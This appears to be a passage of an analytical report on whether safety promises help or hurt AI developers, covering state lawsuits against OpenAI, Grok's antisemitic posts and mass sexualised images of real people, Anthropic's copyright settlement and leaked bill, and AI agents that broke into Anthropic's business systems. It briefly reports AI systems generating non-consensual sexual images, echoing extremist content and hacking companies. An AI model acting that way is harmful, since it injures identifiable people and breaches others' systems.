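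Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people, and complains that its advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI should have kept its concerns quiet. Repeating the warnings from its technical reports on the sign-up page might have helped OpenAI's defence, because a warning in a technical report does little for a parent who never reads it.

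OpenAI's safety promises give Florida an additional claim, perhaps more violations to count, and a better story to tell a jury. They don't raise the maximum penalty per violation, which is the same for unfair practices as for deceptive ones. Only one of the ten examples in Florida's first claim, for unfair practices, mentions a false representation of safety. The rest include missing age checks, features that encourage compulsive use and inadequate testing. Florida also sues for negligence.

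Florida's lawsuit includes many pages on Altman's honesty, including former colleagues' accusations of lying. Consumer law doesn't require proof of bad faith, so this material may be there mostly to persuade. If jurors believe the company never meant what it said, they would be reacting to hypocrisy in the strict sense, regardless of the judge's instructions on the law.

### Nine more states

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. Arizona titled its press release *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans".

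It is safer to treat the eight states' suits against OpenAI as one legal theory that eight offices found worth adopting than as eight separate judgments that its safety claims were deceptive. The states coordinated the suits, used the same counsel and filed large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states' accusations went beyond harm to teenagers. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accused OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, a reference to the summer's break-ins, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". AI developers use the same vocabulary in their own warnings, and it now appears in a consumer-protection suit. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas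 sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack", while conceding that no system can be perfect. The full statement appears in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI was answering an accusation about its safety claims with another safety claim, this time comparing itself with its rivals. It also asked for rules that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", which is fair if competitors' chatbots are just as risky.

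In August, two months before the suits, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune noted that all the states' allegations might date from before that launch. The states answered that it was far from clear that the new version was less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had just found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended. If the group is right, "industry-leading" could still be true, but only as a comparison with other chatbots.

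California's attorney general sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Seven of the eight October plaintiffs were Republicans, so California's suit is some evidence that the deception theory appeals to Democrats too.

OpenAI has now attracted far more state lawsuits than Character.AI, but its size may be enough to explain this. According to the October suits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, which makes OpenAI the obvious target for a state office that can bring only one big case. The states had also just seen that such cases can bring in money, even from a company that had done much less safety branding than OpenAI. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying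 ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, five months before any state sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. If the template came from a case against an entertainment company, these suits can't have depended on a safety promise.

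### Rules that follow the product

Officials who wrote to AI companies about children mostly didn't distinguish between them by reputation. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a dozen companies and products to stop hurting children. The recipients listed in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) range from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to xAI and small companion apps such as Nomi. The attorneys general did single out Meta, but they did so for its conduct, because internal documents showed that it had allowed its assistants to flirt with children.

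In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and what they do to protect minors. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC seems to have looked for products that children use. Snap isn't a prominent AI developer, but its chatbot is inside an app full of teenagers. Anthropic, the developer with the strongest safety brand, restricts Claude to adults, which is probably a better explanation than leniency for its absence from the list.

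California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts those that a business uses only for customer service. A general assistant could qualify if people use it for company, even if its developer never describes it as a companion. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

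The law makes no allowance for a company's record. It requires operators to publish their suicide-prevention procedures, so a developer can't avoid making a checkable statement about safety. These procedures also stop being much of a selling point once every competitor has to publish them.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025, and in October 2025 senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. Both regulate by type of product, as does the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026 and covers software, including AI. Under the directive, injured people won't have to prove that a developer was careless, so a reputation for care will be little help as a defence. A safety promise could hurt the developer, because courts will decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and they must consider how the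 company presented it.

### What jurors might do with a promise

The Raines have asked for a jury trial. In their November study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how jurors might divide the fault. They gave each of 199 American adults two of four stories in which an AI system played a part in a $100,000 loss. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

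Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the final round, they learned a rule for converting fault into money and saw on a calculator how much each party would pay.

About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. When they could no longer blame the AI, its share often didn't all go to the company. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of that could be rescaling, in which people keep the remaining shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could check, the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would explain.

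One participant had assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30, even though its own product could no longer be blamed. Where courts subtract the victim's share from the damages, the most that victim could recover on a $100,000 loss would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. This could matter to OpenAI, whose defence in the Raine case rests partly on how Adam used ChatGPT. But the victims in Nguyen and colleagues' stories were adults who lost money, and jurors may be much less willing to blame a child who died.

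The study offers less evidence about promises, because it doesn't separate them from other sources of an obligation to prevent harm. In 84 percent of comparisons, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party with more of an obligation or ability to prevent the harm, compared with 58 percent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. But participants only answered yes or no on whether an obligation existed. If they already think that anyone who runs a chatbot for teenagers must protect them, a promise to do so wouldn't change their answer.

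The only explicit promise in the four stories came from a victim, a shop owner who had assured a neighbour he would manage their shared server properly. He got 41 percent of the fault on average, but no version of the story omitted his assurance, so its effect is unknown.

In the manuscript story, one participant did invent a promise by the company. This person first put 10 percent of the fault on the company, then raised it to 51 percent on the assumption that the company had given users reason to believe their data would be safe. If that imagined assurance caused the increase, OpenAI's real assurances to parents could be very costly in front of a jury. But the participant had also just learned that a company 51 percent at fault could have to pay the user's share as well, and may have wanted that result first and thought of the promise afterwards.

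## What happened to Grok, whose maker promised less

xAI, the maker of Grok, has made fewer safety promises than OpenAI and Anthropic, so critics and state lawyers have fewer to quote against it. If broken promises drive blame, people should judge xAI less harshly than a safety-branded developer for the same harm, but if goodwill protects developers, they should judge xAI more harshly because it has earned so little. The comparison is imperfect because xAI did make some safety claims.

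### What xAI had promised

Musk's frequent warnings about AI weren't promises about Grok. At most, they may have led people to expect that he would build it with care. But xAI advertised Grok as less likely to refuse requests, as well as truthful and objective. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, an Associated Press story (Rankin, 2026), quotes the company's early pitch that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". A user who chose Grok for that reason could hardly feel deceived when it answered such questions.

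xAI addressed its more formal commitments to specialists. In May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that agreed, at a summit in Seoul, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It released a draft in February 2025, promised a revision within three months and took about six. The framework mainly concerns catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons, so racist posts and fake nudes fall largely outside it.

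European law also required safety statements from X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Later events contradicted this safety claim, though X had made it to meet a legal requirement, not to win customers.

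In terms of the combined formula, xAI's safety claims were weak, and few people outside specialist circles knew about them. xAI is therefore a useful approximation of the "no claims" case, at least for the general public.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then launched a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Four days after the posts, xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

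Safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly, Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible" and wrote that it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. He also criticised Grok's companion mode, which he thought amplified users' emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless".

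Barak and Marks compared xAI with other developers rather than accusing it of breaking a promise. Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as firms that publish such documents. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google had "issues", but wrote that they "at least do something" to test models before release and record the results.

This counts against the idea that a developer can avoid blame by promising little. Once several companies publish their safety tests, specialists expect every company to do so, even one that never advertised it. Safety branding by some developers can therefore increase the blame others receive. The formula misses this because it treats the blame for an unbranded developer as fixed.

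Barak and Marks both worked for competitors that benefit from the comparison, although Barak insisted that "it's not about competition". Nobody could point to a system card, which supported their main factual claim, but it was harder to establish whether xAI had done any testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, xAI had exposed itself to a charge of recklessness by not publishing its tests. It released a model card for Grok 4 that August.

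Hendrycks also signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. His advisory role explains his earlier defence of xAI more simply than a belief that false assurances are worse than silence, though that belief would fit both actions. In defending xAI, he disputed only one factual claim and did not vouch for the company's safety as a whole.

Officials did much less than might seem necessary from the researchers' language. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, mainly over insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. On July 14, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had received one of the same size in June. The Pentagon must have begun negotiating before the posts, so the award doesn't show that it forgave xAI. Still,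 neither the posts nor the missing system card stopped the sale, and two developers with far more safety branding didn't get larger contracts.

### The sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users, and many of them asked it to undress real people in photographs. The North Carolina Department of Justice cited a New York Times finding that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41 percent of which, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted about 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) says that count covered eight days, though another account gives 11.

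xAI first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. It went further under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, which also reports that a Commission official found the fixes unconvincing. The table lists the main official actions. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

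| Authority | Start | Legal basis | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | January 2026 | National powers to block services | Grok | Both blocks were temporary |
| Ofcom, UK | January 12 | Online Safety Act | X | Ofcom is deciding whether X broke the law |
| California attorney general | January 14 | State civil law and criminal law on child abuse images | xAI | Cease-and-desist letter sent January 16; no penalty known |
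| European Commission | January 26 | Digital Services Act (DSA) | X | Open |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | February 17 | GDPR | X | No outcome known |
| Virginia and Oregon | November 23 | State consumer law | SpaceX, X and the former xAI | Pending |

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom could only examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network.

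In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts. They found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography. X changed its systems, and on October 14 Ofcom dropped that part of the case, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Before Ofcom can fine X over the rest of the case, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

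The European case also depends on risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) said officials would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok's functions in the EU. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and too little data access for researchers, not for Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but Vergnolle was still treating the Grok investigation as open on December 3.

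Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using Europeans' personal data to make the images, built protections into the service, and carried out the required impact assessment. None of the three European cases depends on whether X or xAI had advertised itself as safe.

### What American officials objected to

American officials treated the images to some extent as a problem with AI in general. On January 13, eight senators asked X and other AI companies about sexualised deepfakes, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). This was spillover, since companies that had blocked requests for such images had to answer questions prompted by xAI's. The Senate also unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims of such deepfakes sue. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker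 xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* links the bill to the flood of images on X, and describes a private suit accusing xAI of taking "little to no action" to prevent them.

On January 23, however, 35 state attorneys general wrote specifically to xAI. They acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but thought Grok "merits special attention" because xAI had made the images easy to generate and had designed some of the chatbot's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). The attorneys general singled out xAI for what looked like a deliberate choice, unlike the signatories of the November statement, who had singled out Anthropic for its promises.

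The attorneys general also urged xAI "to be a leader in this space", which suggests that the company's limited safety branding hadn't lowered their expectations.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on November 23, in what *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the first state lawsuits against the company. Virginia mainly argues that xAI kept safeguards weak on purpose because it wanted sexual content to win users for a "lagging product". As evidence, the state cites the "spicy mode" in xAI's marketing and published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" didn't necessarily mean a person was underage.

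But the states also accuse the company of deception. In January, the company said it had a "zero tolerance" policy for child sexual exploitation, and X announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that these assurances were false or misleading, because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform. In response to the lawsuits, the company said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and contacts the police where appropriate.

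A developer in a crisis will find it very hard to stay silent about safety, because regulators, app users and reporters all want to hear that it has fixed the problem. Once it says so, any further failure contradicts a recent, specific promise. xAI's modest claims before December may have spared it an accusation of long-standing hypocrisy, but its January assurances gave two states grounds for much the same kind of deception claim that others had brought against OpenAI.

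### What the two episodes cost

No authority is known to have fined xAI or X over either the antisemitic posts or the sexualised images. This isn't yet evidence of leniency, since Italy took 19 months to fine OpenAI after blocking ChatGPT, and the investigations into X began less than a year ago. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 violations, the total would be $250 million, just over 1% of the $20 billion that xAI announced it had raised on January 6, while the images were spreading. xAI could therefore afford a penalty, but the fundraising doesn't show what investors thought of the scandal, because they had probably committed most of the money earlier.

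Government work also continued. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The Pentagon, which fell out with Anthropic over military use, evidently cared more about a developer's willingness to accept its terms than about the developer's reputation for safety.

The effect on users is unclear. The Record says Grok's user base "exploded overnight" in December as people discovered what the image tool could do. Vergnolle cites an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, a year in which Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members most of the time. Without a comparable estimate for the spring, nobody can say how many users left when the restrictions arrived, or whether they left in disgust or because the tool no longer did what they wanted. xAI's net trust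 fell over the year to April 2026, but people who distrust a product may never have used it.

xAI also had costs that don't appear in a fine or a contract. It had to restrict a popular feature, lost access to two countries for a time and now faces lawyers and investigators in several jurisdictions. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) adds an inquiry by Britain's privacy regulator and a criminal raid on X's Paris offices.

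### Severity, ownership and politics

xAI's safety branding barely changed in the six months between the antisemitic posts and the images, so it can't explain why the reaction to the images was much stronger. The type of harm probably explains most of the difference. Racist speech is largely legal in the United States, whereas sexual images of children are a crime there and in most other countries. The images also harmed identifiable people who had never chosen to use Grok. Officials in January already knew about the July posts, which may have strengthened their reaction.

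Owning X made the harm worse and made it easier for European regulators to act. Users could generate an image and publish it to a large audience in the same place. Ofcom's and the Commission's cases both rest on duties that apply to X as a social network. If a chatbot company without a social network had produced the same images, Ofcom would have faced the gap in its powers that put xAI out of reach, whatever that company had promised. X would also have faced some of the pressure without the images. *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Molloy, 2026) announces the Irish media regulator's investigation of X's age checks, which concerns the platform. *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a separate privacy dispute, in which X suspended training on data gathered by an AI agent. Counting these as punishment for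 the images would exaggerate the reaction.

Musk's politics seem to have mattered less in the early response than one might expect. The 35 attorneys general came from both parties, the Senate vote was unanimous, and Malaysia and Indonesia had no obvious partisan reason to act. Politics may have mattered more later. The two attorneys general who sued in November are Democrats, and Vergnolle writes that the Trump administration has put intense pressure on Europe to scale back DSA enforcement. That pressure would tend to protect X, so Musk's political connections could have made the European reaction milder as well as harsher.

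With those influences removed, little of the reaction can be attributed to xAI's low promises, which plainly didn't protect it. The harsh reaction fits the prediction that a company without goodwill gets more blame, but regulators would probably have pursued Anthropic too over a few million sexualised images. A proper test would need a safety-branded developer whose model had produced such images on a similar scale, and none is known.

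xAI is also an imperfect example of a developer with no safety brand, because it had cultivated a different one. Virginia's lawyers quote its promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak" as evidence that executives knew what the tool might do. Godfrey's idea of character evidence works against xAI here, because the company had spent two years advertising that its chatbot would do what others refused to. That made the excuse of an accident less believable than it would have been from a company that had said nothing at all. The formula allows goodwill to fall to zero but no lower, and xAI's may have been below that.

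## Scandals that are not about safety at safety-branded developers

People expect AI safety work to prevent harms like Grok's images, but developers also get into trouble over how they obtain data, treat staff, lobby and compete. The combined formula predicts that a good reputation protects a developer best in these cases, because the domain match is low.

When a scandal has little to do with safety, critics can still connect it to safety by arguing from character. They can say that a company that cuts corners with authors or employees will also cut corners when it tests its models. The cases below differ in whether anyone made this argument and whether it caught on.

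### The pirated books

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. In 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), the settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

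Copyright law is enough to explain the $1.5 billion settlement, even though the sum looks like a punishment. American courts can award from $750 per infringed work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that comes to roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Any company facing damages in that range might pay $1.5 billion to avoid a jury, whatever its reputation.

The Associated Press story doesn't mention Anthropic's safety claims. Critics could have used the case to question the company's character, since downloading millions of pirated books is hard to pass off as an accident. But one accusation of hypocrisy was about training data. Mark Suman, who runs the startup Maple, found it odd that Anthropic objects to others training models on Claude's answers when it had itself learned from the internet without paying royalties. The same complaint could be made against a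 developer that had never mentioned safety.

This fits the prediction that a failure far from the promised domain brings little or no hypocrisy penalty, but the evidence is thin because a few news reports and one startup founder can't represent critics in general. It also doesn't show leniency, because copyright owners have brought dozens of similar cases and people may see piracy as a habit of the whole industry.

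### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused or later broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

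Critics immediately connected this apparent labour dispute to safety, and they barely needed the argument from character to do so. Employees are often the only people who know whether a developer skipped a test, so an agreement that silences them removes a safeguard. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this case in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, and asked AI companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. California's AI safety law, SB 53, later included protections for whistleblowers.

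Critics could also question Altman's honesty. If he had signed documents that contradicted his account, people had some reason to doubt his other assurances. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove he lied, but it made his claim of ignorance harder to accept.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the agreements themselves hurt OpenAI's safety reputation. The story broke in the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling superhuman AI, announced that they were leaving. Their departures, and Leike's statement that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", would have led people to question OpenAI's commitment to safety anyway.

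Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism of the company. He wrote that these clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The admission attracted far less attention than OpenAI's scandal. That might be leniency, but the offence was also smaller, because Anthropic's clauses came with severance pay and didn't threaten equity that people had already earned.

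### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on October 16, 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

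Even above the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who later listed Anthropic's failings, pointed out that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

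Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require independent evaluations and override some state laws, but Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's.

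Journalists tied the bill to Anthropic's safety brand within days. Hashim wrote that it made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, called it awkward for a company that had built its name on tough AI rules. The summary line of *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab".

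Anthropic had long argued that leading the field would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to get strong rules. Its promises therefore covered its lobbying on AI safety, and the formula predicts a penalty there. Observers did not have to infer anything about model testing from the lobbying.

Some evidence suggests that people held Anthropic to a higher standard than they had held legislators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to objections about the risk thresholds by saying that they came directly from California law. Mowshowitz conceded that the objections had been just as valid before, but he thought the balance of power had since shifted and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face now gave critics real examples to cite. People can therefore be angrier about the same threshold in October 2026 than they were when it appeared in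 a 2025 statute, even if they don't care who proposed it.

Cimino called the text a starting point for discussion that left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state law, which he said was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, and accused the company of putting its business interests first in its position on the power to block models. Hashim thought Anthropic wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. If so, it acted more from fear than greed, and may still believe what it says about AI risk.

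The accusation persisted among advocates, who were still citing the bill to criticize Anthropic when it went public in November. They would probably have opposed the same draft from Meta, but they couldn't have accused Meta of abandoning its founding purpose.

### The slowdown suit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim the companies made an illegal deal that would leave subscribers with less for their money.

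The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, which they think lets each company avoid responsibility for its own conduct. They don't mind if a company slows down by itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law.

This lawsuit is almost the opposite of a hypocrisy charge, because the plaintiffs are suing the companies for acting on the dangers they warn of. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, nevertheless attacked the companies' motives, using their own warning as a reason not to trust them. He said AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between profit-making companies controlled its safety.

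To win, the plaintiffs must prove an actual agreement, and rivals who publicly take the same view haven't necessarily made one. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety talks, which suggests he knew about the legal risk but hadn't yet struck a deal. Altman's reply, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, is easier to use against the companies.

Good intentions would be a poor defence if developers had agreed to restrict competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make construction less safe. A safety reputation might make jurors more sympathetic, but it doesn't change that rule.

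The suit is weak evidence of a special penalty for safety branding. SpaceXAI promises far less than Anthropic but is also a defendant, because Musk endorsed the slowdown too. No court is known to have ruled on the case, so it is too early to tell whether the accusation of self-serving safety talk will succeed.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

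Whether this was a safety failure depends on what people think Anthropic promised to protect. Its security commitments mainly concern its models, which a thief could strip of safeguards and misuse, and Anthropic said the intruders hadn't reached them. A stolen salary list is an ordinary corporate embarrassment, but someone who thinks a careful company should be careful everywhere will see little difference between that and a safety failure. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the hypocrisy penalty outweighs goodwill in this case.

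If accurate, Anthropic's account reflects quite well on its security. The company said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's product. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Tangermann thought Anthropic "appeared to downplay" the hack, but didn't contrast it with the company's safety claims. Experts saw it as a sign that AI developers manage their software suppliers badly. An unnamed Trump official worried that China might be able to do the same, which is a concern about weak defences rather than Anthropic's sincerity. Cathedral's interests may also have softened the reaction. It sells cybersecurity, so it profits from a famous victim, and its connection to Musk, who owns a competitor, gave readers sympathetic to Anthropic a reason to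 discount its account.

### How broad claims widen the target

Critics argued purely from character less often than one might expect. The link to safety was strongest where the conduct itself affected safety, as with silenced employees and a weak bill. This supports the formula's emphasis on domain match. However, the domain depends on how the developer words its promise, and a broad word such as "responsible" covers almost anything a company does. The table shows which conduct would contradict each of three possible claims if the accusations are true. The entries are judgments, some of them debatable.

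| Conduct | "We test for catastrophic risks" | "We put safety first" | "We are responsible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking books from pirate sites | No | No | Yes |
| Threatening leavers' equity | Only if it hides skipped tests | Partly | Yes |
| Lobbying for a weak safety bill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illegally agreeing with rivals to slow down | No | No | Yes |
| Letting intruders reach staff records | No | Partly | Yes |

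A broad claim is usually vaguer, so each contradiction should bring a smaller penalty, but more incidents will contradict it. Suppose a developer has one safety failure and four other scandals, and p, the weight on broken promises, is 20. With a narrow, strong claim (c = 0.8), the domain match might be 1 for the safety failure and 0.1 for each of the other scandals. The safety failure then adds 16 points and the others add 1.6 each, for a total penalty of 22.4. With a broad, weaker claim (c = 0.5) and a domain match of 0.7 for every incident, each adds only 7 points, but the total is 35. These numbers are invented too, and the result would reverse if people took the broad claim much less seriously.

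A developer doesn't fully control how broadly its safety claim is understood, because critics restate it. Hashim described Anthropic as the company that would take costly actions and push for tough regulation "even if that harms its own interests". That is a far more demanding promise than "safety-first company", and almost any profitable decision could seem to break it. Anthropic had encouraged this reading by drawing attention to its sacrifices, such as the lost Pentagon contract. Sacrifices that make a developer look sincere may therefore also lead people to think it has promised more.

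Vague claims are safer under consumer law, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer the word "responsible", even though it gives journalists and advocates more grounds for criticism.

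## How politics divides the reception of safety claims in the United States and Europe

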